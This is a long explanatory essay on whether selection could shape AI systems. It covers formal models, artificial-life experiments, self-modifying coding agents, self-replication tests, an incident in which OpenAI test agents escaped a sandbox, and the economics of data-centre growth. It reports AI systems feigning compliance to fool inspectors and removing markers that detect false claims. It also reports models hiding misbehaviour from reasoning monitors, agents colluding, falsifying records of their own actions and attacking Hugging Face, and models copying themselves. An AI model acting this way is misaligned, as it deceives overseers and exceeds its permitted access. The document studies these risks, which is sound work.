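If *r* is 0.2 only because people restore the wrong machines, a smaller human population can restore fewer machines. Shared failures then reduce the number of machines, which reduces the harm and lets the population recover. Lo and Zhao prove that in this case the human population cannot shrink towards zero, provided the harm machines can do has an upper limit and people's capacity to repair machines falls to zero as their numbers do. In one of their simulations, people decline, the machines collapse, people recover and the machines begin to grow again.

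This protection is weaker than it may seem. In the proof, the population can become very small and still recover, whereas a few hundred real survivors might not. The proof also does not cover how people would live during the decline.

Luck can decide the outcome when the machines have some capacity of their own and people's capacity grows with their numbers. Lo and Zhao show two simulations that start identically. In one, five failures in the first human generation hold the machines back, which gives people time to multiply. People's help becomes more valuable, and the machines' helpfulness rises above what people need. In the other, only one early failure occurs, the machines grow faster, and people die out. Early breakdowns, which data centre operators try to prevent, helped people in this model. In 1,000 such simulations, people came out ahead within ten human generations 52 per cent of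 the time.

### When punishment rewards pretence

People might also restrict the copying of machines that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four types of machine under such a rule. The first stays self-directed and risks being restricted, the second complies, the third uses resources to look compliant, and the fourth uses resources to copy itself outside people's control.

In their example, complying reduces the number of copies a machine leaves by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge one in ten self-directed machines and one in ten compliant ones, but pretenders always fool them. The table shows how many copies each type leaves for every 100 that an unpunished self-directed machine would leave.

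| Copies lost as a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| 30 per cent | 73 | 87 | 85 | 80 |
| 90 per cent | 19 | 82 | 85 | 80 |

Compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A lighter penalty is too weak to make compliance worthwhile. A heavier one favours pretence, because inspectors wrongly punish a tenth of the compliant machines, and those machines lose more from the mistake as the penalty grows.

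More accurate inspection solves this problem. With the same costs and an error rate of 5 per cent instead of 10, a machine does better by complying than by pretending to comply or escaping, however heavy the penalty. The example therefore supports spending more on inspectors before increasing fines. However, it assumes that a machine can always buy a perfect disguise at a fixed price. Real disguises might be cheaper, more expensive or less reliable.

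### Copies that act alike

Insurance by mixing works only if some instances help while others don't. But copies of one model share the same weights, so they may all do the same thing in the same situation. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which all instances of a lineage act together. Selection then favours either always helping or never helping. In the worked example, the lineage becomes completely self-directed once *r* is above about 0.075, instead of 0.31. If real copies behave alike, a small amount of self-repair could be enough to remove the incentive to help.

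They acknowledge this limitation and several others. Their model leaves out the companies that develop and deploy AI, and describes AI's effect on the human population with a simple formula instead of working it out from jobs, prices or food. It also usually assumes the machines reach the favoured *f* immediately.

Machines could take a long time to get close to the favoured share. In three simulations that started just after people's restrictions on the machines ended, it typically took 600 to 2,200 machine generations. At the assumed pace, that is 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,300 years. Laws, companies and the machines themselves would have changed many times by then, so although the favoured share shows the direction of selection, it is a poor forecast of what AI will be like in any particular century.

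### Machines and companies that plan ahead

AI changes through deliberate planning as well as blind selection. A company that expects its data centre to fail can buy backup servers this year, without waiting for lineages that lack them to die out.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares blind selection with two other processes. In one, machines learn and pass on what they have learned. In the other, they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If the machines learn well enough, blind selection is the slowest of the three, because it can only spread behaviour that some machines already have, and those machines may be very rare at first. But if the test doesn't measure what people want, trying more variants leads the machines to the wrong behaviour sooner.

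In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models AI systems that design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each system gets. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree. A system that does well now may have worse descendants than a mediocre one, so long-run success depends on the whole branch. Success doesn't have to increase over time, but Harris proves that it approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some chance of starting a line of unchanged copies.

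Harris's result about deception is close to Lo and Zhao's result about penalties. If a system can gain extra computing power by fooling human judges, selection favours deception as well as real ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. That would help with tasks such as proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer. It would help less with judging whether a system is good for people, which is much harder to turn into a scored task.

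### Which people have the leverage?

Lo and Zhao mostly treat people as one population that both restores the machines and is helped or harmed by what the machines do. In practice these may be different people. A company's technicians restore the systems that earn the company money, whether or not those systems harm a town downstream. From the town's point of view, the technicians' choices could be close to random, or worse than random.

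*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Aydin Mohseni, 2026) models an AI population and a human population bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. Suppose an AI with no concern for people could achieve 80 per cent as much without their help as with it. It would give up at most 20 per cent of the resources to keep that help. If people need more than 20 per cent to be as well off as they were before AI, any bargain the AI would accept leaves them worse off than before. Making the AI more powerful doesn't change this limit, because it multiplies what the AI can achieve with and without people's help by the same factor. As in Lo and Zhao's model, the outcome depends on how well the AI can manage without people.

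People could also hold out for a larger share if they could seriously damage the AI when talks failed, but Mohseni expects that threat to weaken as AI grows more capable.

A large contribution from people doesn't guarantee them a good deal, either. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. For example, if a hundred towns want to host a data centre, the one chosen will probably get less for it than a town with the only suitable power line would. Bargaining power comes from controlling something the AI cannot get elsewhere. A company that makes an indispensable chip may do very well, but everybody else depends on how that company treats them.

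Mohseni's conclusion doesn't rely on blind selection, since his AI could understand the bargain perfectly. But he assumes that machines will need people less as they become more capable. Like Lo and Zhao, he doesn't show that machines will stop needing people, and he notes that new tasks for people could keep appearing.

Two other models address different questions. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, uses coupled equations to study whether a partnership between people and AI is stable. In his simulations, too little governance can let one side dominate, and too much can hold back useful development. Unlike Lo and Zhao, he doesn't ask whether selection would preserve the behaviour the partnership needs. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) links people's thinking skills, data quality and the ability of AI models. In this model, people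 who hand too much thinking to AI may spoil the data it learns from.

### How likely is enough helpfulness?

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values for their model to see how often selection would favour as much helpfulness as people need. They assumed that people offered only restoration and that the machines could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough helpfulness in 2.4 per cent of the combinations. More frequent failures, more accurate choices, a smaller penalty for helpfulness or a lower requirement each raised the figure, but to no more than about 20 per cent. All four together raised it to 99.7 per cent. Adding only a 20 per cent bonus in normal generations raised it from 2.4 to 36 per cent.

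These percentages depend on ranges that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration, so they aren't probabilities that people will survive. The frequency of shared failures is especially uncertain. Lo and Zhao define a shared failure as one that wipes out every instance of a lineage, after which nobody restores it, and they found no record of such an event.

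## Experiments and field reports on copying and selection among AI systems

Lo and Zhao work out what would follow if AI lineages copied themselves, varied and competed. Since about 1990, experimenters have built software that does these things, and they have learned a good deal about how selection changes programs. It is harder to find out whether selection is already happening among AI systems outside experiments.

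### Tierra and Avida

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. He ran it in Tierra, a virtual computer, and published the results in 1991. Tierra flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from their parents. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest. Ray didn't give the programs a task or score them. A program left many descendants if it copied itself quickly and avoided deletion.

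Short programs take less time to copy, and programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying, and reproduced by running the copying code of a longer neighbour. Ray had not designed these parasites. They couldn't take over completely, because they couldn't reproduce without hosts. Then hosts appeared that the parasites couldn't exploit, followed by programs that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves.

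This was natural selection, since Tierra met all three of Lewontin's conditions and nobody chose which programs survived. But Ray had made evolution easier. A random change usually breaks ordinary software, so he designed Tierra's instructions to make altered programs more likely to run. Even so, the runs eventually stopped producing much that was new.

In Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began developing in 1993, programs that solved small logic problems got extra processor time and could copy themselves faster. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves. A difficult logic function evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler ones, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the difficult one.

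Ofria also wanted to stop his Avida programs from evolving to copy faster, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying speeds began to rise again. The inputs in the test differed from those in the main environment, and the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test inputs. Mutation and selection had produced something similar to the software that Volkswagen's engineers wrote to recognise emissions tests, even though the Avida programs were far too simple to understand what a test was.

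Programs in Tierra and Avida can't do anything outside their virtual computers. *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post on the paper by Müller and colleagues, distinguishes such simulations from AI systems that could change themselves through evolution, and treats only the latter as a worry.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, came closer to the second kind. They worked with coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with ordinary software that gives the model tools, such as a file editor, and directs how it goes about a job. The language model stayed the same throughout, and only the software around it evolved. Each round had four steps:

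1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent takes a coding test.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent and ran 80 rounds over about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a set of real faults in software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had acquired a more precise file editor and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

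The improvements also carried over to another model. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer language model into the original agent and the best evolved one, the original solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. In two control experiments, progress soon slowed when the original agent wrote all the changes, and a run that kept only the latest working agent also did worse. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that always built on the current top scorer would have missed them.

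The researchers set the selection rule, and the agents could not edit it. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rose with its score and fell with the number of working offspring it already had. Suppose, as a simplification, that the chance is proportional to the score divided by one more than the number of offspring. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four offspring gets a weight of 10, while one that scores 30 per cent and has none gets a weight of 30, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to become a parent. Nature has no such rule, but Zhang and colleagues used it to keep one successful family from taking over, much as a breeder avoids using the same champion for every litter.

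This was a supervised breeder scenario, with agents confined to isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour, but warned that if a test leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify whatever the test misses. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part in the research, described a small example. Some agents falsely claimed to have used tools, so the researchers began scoring agents on how rarely they did this. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims.

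Lo and Zhao point to a related result by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised AI models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped revealing it there. As in Avida, changing what the test could detect was easier than changing the behaviour.

Later systems give agents more control over the process. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by all its descendants, which addresses Harris's point that a system that does well now may have a poor future. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, which is closer to learning than to evolution because the agent leaves no offspring.

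A third system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). This gives the agents more influence over which variants arise. People can still steer such a system if they decide which variants survive, though the variants may be harder to understand.

### Drift without reproduction

An agent can also change its behaviour without having descendants. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that read a record of their past decisions and rewards before making each new decision. In the first experiment, a model solved maths problems with or without a programming tool. A correct answer added 1.2 units to its reward on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 units, and working without it subtracted 0.2.

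The tool is worth its extra 0.5 units if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or more than 10 on a hard one. So it makes sense to skip the tool on easy problems and use it on hard ones. Han and colleagues gave the models a growing number of easy problems, up to five, and then tested them on hard ones. One model, which they had rewarded in training for using the tool, at first used it on 57 per cent of the hard problems. After five rounds, the model used the tool on 17 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

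Han and colleagues describe such drift as self-interested, but this model had learned a habit that reduced its rewards. It saved about 0.2 units per hard problem by using the tool less, but lost about 0.7 by getting more answers wrong.

The second experiment gave eight agents the chance to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent. If too few did, each colluder lost 20 per cent, and agents that stayed out kept what they had. Every agent could see what the others had done. When four colluders were enough, the agents chose to collude 77 per cent of the time before training. One kind of training against collusion cut this to 57 per cent and another to 36 per cent.

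If the eight agents decide independently and each colludes at a rate of 77 per cent, at least four collude in about 98 per cent of first rounds. At a rate of 57 per cent, at least four collude in about 78 per cent of first rounds, and at 36 per cent, in about 31 per cent. The first round matters a great deal because the other agents imitate success. In one group, five agents colluded, then seven, then all eight. When collusion needed six or eight participants, early attempts mostly failed, and collusion often fell to almost nothing by the third round. The sample is small. The percentages match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, and seven games with eight players would give 56 decisions.

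A third experiment partly contradicts the paper's claim that training gives little protection. Eight agents bargained over a number, with some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. Untrained agents increasingly gave in to the other side, but trained ones kept to their roles through all six rounds.

The agents in these experiments did not reproduce, and their weights did not change as they learned. Deleting the records would have restored their original habits. But many AI products now keep memories of earlier work, and agents that share memories can pass on a habit without anybody copying a model.

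### Tests of self-replication

A lineage of AI systems could evolve outside human choice only if its members could copy themselves. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two openly available models did this when told to replicate. One produced a separate working copy in 50 per cent of trials, and the other in 90 per cent. The researchers had given the models software for operating a computer, and nobody was trying to stop them.

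The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-replication into separate skills, such as obtaining computing power and staying in operation. It reported in December 2025 that success rates on tests of these skills had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI ran the tests in controlled, simplified settings, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would fare against a company's security staff.

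Completing every step in a row is also harder than completing each one separately. If copying takes four steps and each works 60 per cent of the time, an attempt succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. But a low success rate is less reassuring if a copy can keep trying after it fails. If each copy can make ten attempts before somebody finds and deletes it, it leaves 1.3 new copies on average and the population grows. With five attempts, it leaves 0.65 and the population dies out. This average is again the feedback gain, and it depends as much on how quickly people find the copies as on how capable the model is.

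Even a growing population would not evolve if every copy were perfect, because selection would have nothing to act on.

### The Hugging Face incident

*Evolving AI*, posted in April 2026, questioned whether a sandbox would be enough to contain evolving AI. In July, agents at OpenAI got out of a sandbox, although nobody had set out to evolve them. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone, but one that was stuck on a seemingly impossible task found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used. It asked for help, and others replied.

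*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had learned how to derive the answers to their tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack was pointless.

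Whether the incident met Lewontin's conditions depends on what counts as an individual. There are at least three candidates.

| | The agents | Techniques on the message board | Habits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly one model, with different tasks and budgets | Many rival methods | Many ways of approaching a task |
| Heredity | OpenAI started agents from stored weights | Agents copied methods from posted notes | Updated weights carried habits into later agents |
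| Unequal reproduction | OpenAI's schedule set the numbers | Some methods reached hundreds of agents | Habits that earned rewards became more common |

The agents fit the conditions worst. About 95 per cent of them ran the same internal research model. The number of agents on the board rose on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched more, and agents that were good at cheating didn't gain offspring by it. One agent had something like an heir, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, to which it handed its notes. The newcomer then sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. But OpenAI had already started the newcomer, which received the notes as a new employee receives a predecessor's files.

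The techniques fit the ecosystem scenario much better, though on a small scale. Agents developed increasingly sophisticated methods for falsifying the record of their own actions and posted these methods for others. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agents they examined had used one. When an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another repeated it and posted the instructions, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. No person decided which methods spread, but the agents improved them on purpose rather than by chance. This lasted about eleven days, until OpenAI began stopping the test runs, and it depended on computers that OpenAI supplied.

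Agents with the same weights and similar problems will often have the same idea independently, so repetition isn't always evidence of copying. For example, the agent that started the main message board didn't know that other agents had started a different one five hours earlier.

The habits are the most troubling of the three. Agents built a message board during training in May. OpenAI's engineers wiped it in early July without realising how much it mattered, but the agents' tendency to write messages remained, and within days they had built another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI's technical report adds that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, so a larger share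 of it was serious.

OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a side effect of training models to work together on authorised team tasks. Training then reinforced it. Nobody had asked for agents that set up secret message boards, but OpenAI's training had made such agents more likely. This is selection in a breeder scenario where the breeder didn't notice one of the traits it was breeding.

Some of the behaviour doesn't fit Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing the test, so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes put pressure on them. Other agents declined to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." These cases don't refute Hendrycks, because an agent that sacrificed its task lost no descendants by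 doing so.

OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, and found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A trait that training has favoured may therefore stay hidden in one setting and appear in another, which makes it harder for developers to select against it.

The evidence has unusual weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. That was too much for anyone to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI and Hugging Face also published their own accounts, so the main facts do not depend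 on the model's analysis alone.

### Personas that users spread

In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the forum LessWrong. She described ChatGPT users whose chatbot had taken on the character of an awakened being, which often brought up spirals and used mystical language. Most cases involved OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some users posted "seeds" on Reddit, texts meant to produce a similar character when someone else pasted them into a chatbot. Others published material they hoped would end up in the training data of later models.

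If Lopez is right, these personas can reproduce without being able to copy files, because people do the copying. A persona that flatters its user and asks for help may spread further than one that does neither. Butler similarly compared machines to plants that rely on bees to reproduce.

Her sample cannot show how common this is. She found her cases mostly among people who posted about them in public, so she would have missed anyone who kept quiet or lost interest after a week. That could make it seem to spread more easily than it does.

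The personas may also not have been copying one another. If thousands of people ask the same model whether it is conscious, they may get similar characters without seeing a seed. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that conversations between two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 often drifted into spiritual themes without any user prompting them to. The same difficulty arises with the two message boards.

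A researcher could test for copying by checking whether an invented word or an odd mistake in one seed turns up in later personas. Mapmakers have sometimes added a street that doesn't exist so that they could recognise a copied map in the same way. To demonstrate selection, the researcher would also have to show that some versions spread further than others because of what they contained.

GPT-4o, the model behind many of these personas, is a better documented case. When OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. A trait that made users fond of the model had kept it running longer. But OpenAI still decided whether to keep it available, and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

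### Did computer worms evolve?

Computer worms are programs that spread from one machine to another without human help, and some have done so for many years. Conficker appeared in November 2008. Its developers released several improved versions over the next few months and then stopped, but a decade later it was still present on hundreds of thousands of computers. If having many copies and many years in a hostile environment were enough for evolution, Conficker should have changed a great deal.

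As far as anyone knows, it didn't. Its known improvements came from its programmers. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so mutations are rare, and most of them stop the program from working. Some viruses do rewrite their own code with each copy to confuse antivirus software, but their programmers built in this ability, and the rewriting doesn't change what the virus does.

A few accidents came closer to evolution. In the 1990s the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev described how Microsoft Word sometimes corrupted the viruses in its documents as it copied them. Some of the corrupted versions could still spread, passing on the change. In 2012 the security company Bitdefender found 40,000 hybrids among ten million infected files, mostly worms that a virus had infected by chance. Such a hybrid could carry both programs to new machines. These cases had variation and heredity, and some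 variants presumably spread better than others. But nobody has documented a long series of such accidents that added up to a new ability.

Language models could remove one of the obstacles. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* showed that a model can often change a program's code without breaking it, and sometimes improves it. In November 2025, Google reported experimental malware that prompted the company's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code to avoid detection. Google judged that the malware was still in development and could not yet do real damage. Because the malware relied on Gemini, Google could also cut it off.

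An AI that carried its own model would not have that weakness, but it would be enormous. Slammer, a worm that spread around the world within minutes in 2003, was 376 bytes long. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 billion bytes, about 370 million times as much. It also needs expensive chips to run at a useful speed, so few computers could host it, and their owners would be more likely to notice. Smaller models and cheaper chips would weaken this protection.

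Selection has produced traits that nobody asked for, both in simple laboratory programs such as Ray's and in the training of capable models such as OpenAI's. Nobody has shown an AI lineage that keeps evolving after people stop deciding which versions run. To show this, a researcher would have to follow AI systems that launch their own successors over many generations and find that inherited differences determined which ones spread.

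## Measurements of the build-out and of its feedback loops

The hardware that AI lineages run on is growing fast. It is much easier to observe than any evolution among the lineages, because a company can keep its training methods private but can hardly hide a data center that draws as much power as a city.

Data centres of every kind used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives a figure of 485 TWh for 2025 in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency has raised its projection for 2030 slightly. In 2025, the IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* projected about 945 TWh, a little more than Japan uses now. The next estimate was 950 TWh,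 and the agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 gives 1,000 TWh, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports.

Data centres' electricity consumption grew by 12 per cent a year in the five years to 2024 and by 17 per cent in 2025. It would have to grow by about 16 per cent a year to reach 1,000 TWh by 2030. This growth is fast but fairly steady. Consumption by data centres built for AI is growing much faster, and rose by 50 per cent in 2025.

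Spending has risen faster still. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their latest combined forecasts for 2026 at $720 to 740 billion, nearly 80 per cent more. The July range was $720 to 745 billion, so the forecasts have stopped rising for now. Spending can grow faster than electricity use partly because companies pay for a data centre well before they switch all of it on.

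Electricity use has kept growing even as AI has become more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If tasks had stayed the same, a tenfold saving and a 50 per cent rise in electricity use would mean fifteen times as many tasks. But the tasks have changed, and making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

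The best-known measurement of the technosphere as a whole is its weight. Emily Elhacham and colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute estimated that the weight of everything people had made reached the dry weight of all living things, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. The human-made mass had been doubling roughly every twenty years. The estimate supports Haff's picture of a planet-wide layer of technology, but it gives almost no information about AI, because most of the mass is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt, and the world's servers are a tiny share of it.

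### Earnings, savings and loans

In the simplest feedback loop, a company sells computing and uses the income to buy more computers. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue was 102.6 per cent higher than a year before and Microsoft's Azure revenue was 48 per cent higher, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

But spending has grown faster than income. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish article on the four companies' accounts, compares the first nine months of each year.

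| January to September | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $402 billion | $498 billion | $96 billion |
| Capital spending | $257 billion | $497 billion | $239 billion |

The extra cash covered only 40 per cent of the extra spending. Some of the rest came from money that used to go to shareholders. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the same months of 2025, and nothing in 2026.

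These accounts allow a crude estimate of the feedback gain. At the nine-month rate, the four companies' operating cash in 2026 is about $128 billion a year higher than in 2025. If all of this increase came from the $410 billion they spent in 2025, and the equipment earns the same amount every year for five or six years, each dollar spent would bring in $1.60 to $1.90, and the gain would be well above one. But these companies also sell advertising and run shops, and some of their growth would have happened without AI. If AI equipment accounts for only half of the increase, each dollar brings in roughly 80 to 90 cents, and the loop needs outside money to keep going. The published accounts don't separate AI income from other income, so we can't tell from them whether the gain is above or below one.

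Outside money now helps fund the build-out. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more than their operations brought in, after a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alphabet planned to sell securities worth $85 billion, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. A chipmaker that helps a customer raise money increases its own sales this year, whether or not demand for the computing follows, so such arrangements can make the feedback loop look stronger than it is. For 2027, Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than they take in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

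### AI doing AI research

A second loop could run with much less construction. If AI helps researchers improve AI, the improved AI may help them more. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a measure of this that Anthropic now publishes. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It either led or collaborated closely with staff in more than 90 per cent of the work, and it did none of the measured work without people.

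Anthropic produced these figures itself. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Its own model, Claude, then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter is too large to be explained by lenient ratings alone, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

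The share of the work that Claude leads is also different from the resulting speedup. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the researchers' time and now take none, the whole job takes 74 per cent as long. Research then goes about 1.35 times as fast, and it can't go any faster until the other tasks take less time. Anthropic has run into this limit. Claude writes code so quickly that the people who review it have become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

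OpenAI's figures also show rising use. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, 250 working days of agent use would cost $150,000, as much as many engineers earn. A company wouldn't pay that much for something it thought useless, but the chart doesn't measure what the research produces.

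### Is the research loop self-sustaining?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to measure this loop. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, which is a stricter test than fast growth.

They split the loop into links and give each link an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its strength. If 1 per cent better algorithms made AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability led to 0.3 per cent better algorithms, the strength would be 0.6. As with any feedback gain, the threshold is one, above which each improvement leads to a bigger improvement.

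For AI research, they multiply three factors:

- The return to research is about 1. Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, and research effort has roughly tripled each year too.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5. They measure capability with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and on this scale doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.
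- The effect of capability on research is *x*, the proportional increase in research effort that one more point on the index brings.

The loop sustains itself if

1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1,

which means that *x* has to be above about 0.15. Each new point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

There is very little direct evidence on *x*, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9 per cent a point and a loop strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think this is too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. A METR survey of technical workers found gains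 of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the strength at 0.14 to 0.28.

But the conclusion that the loop is still too weak could easily be wrong. Another researcher, Anson Ho, estimated that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. With his figure, the return to research is about 2.1, and the engineers' fourfold gain gives a loop strength of about 1.2, above the threshold. The return to research could also be lower than estimated. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of it has achieved less. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

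Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, because each new generation of models has helped researchers more than the last. But it might strengthen only for a while. If two procedures each accounted for half the cost of training a model, and AI could improve only one of them, the total cost could fall by at most half, even if that procedure became free. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, make a similar point with a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. The robot speeds up the harvest at first, but once the lower branches are bare, people have to pick the remaining apples without its help.

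The estimate of 0.56 also leaves out money. In a fuller version of the model, revenue from more capable AI pays for more chips and data, and the strengths of the loops add up. If the research loop were at 0.56, the loops through money would have to add only 0.44 for the whole system to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated those loops yet, so their result applies only to AI research, and the machine network as a whole could be nearer the threshold than the research loop is.

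### Chips that AI helps to design

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on. Google reported in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system, which writes and tests programs, had simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also found a faster way to do a common calculation, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent.

That is real feedback, but a saving of 1 per cent is tiny compared with the growth in the stock of AI computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as about 3.3-fold a year. The loop is also slow, because a better design has no effect until factories have made the chips and data centres have installed them. Design isn't what is scarce at the moment, either. The *World Energy Outlook* lists shortages of memory chips and of advanced packaging, the process that joins chips together, and a better circuit design doesn't add packaging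 capacity. Cunningham and colleagues leave hardware research for later work, so this loop has no figure to compare with 0.56.

### Towns and governments with a stake

Data centres bring in local tax revenue and create work for builders and electricians. A council that relies on the money has a reason to approve more of them, which could make growth harder to stop even if there were no technical feedback loop. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets a large part of its revenue from them. That reliance did not stop its board from ending a rule in 2025 that had let developers build data centres in some areas without a public hearing.

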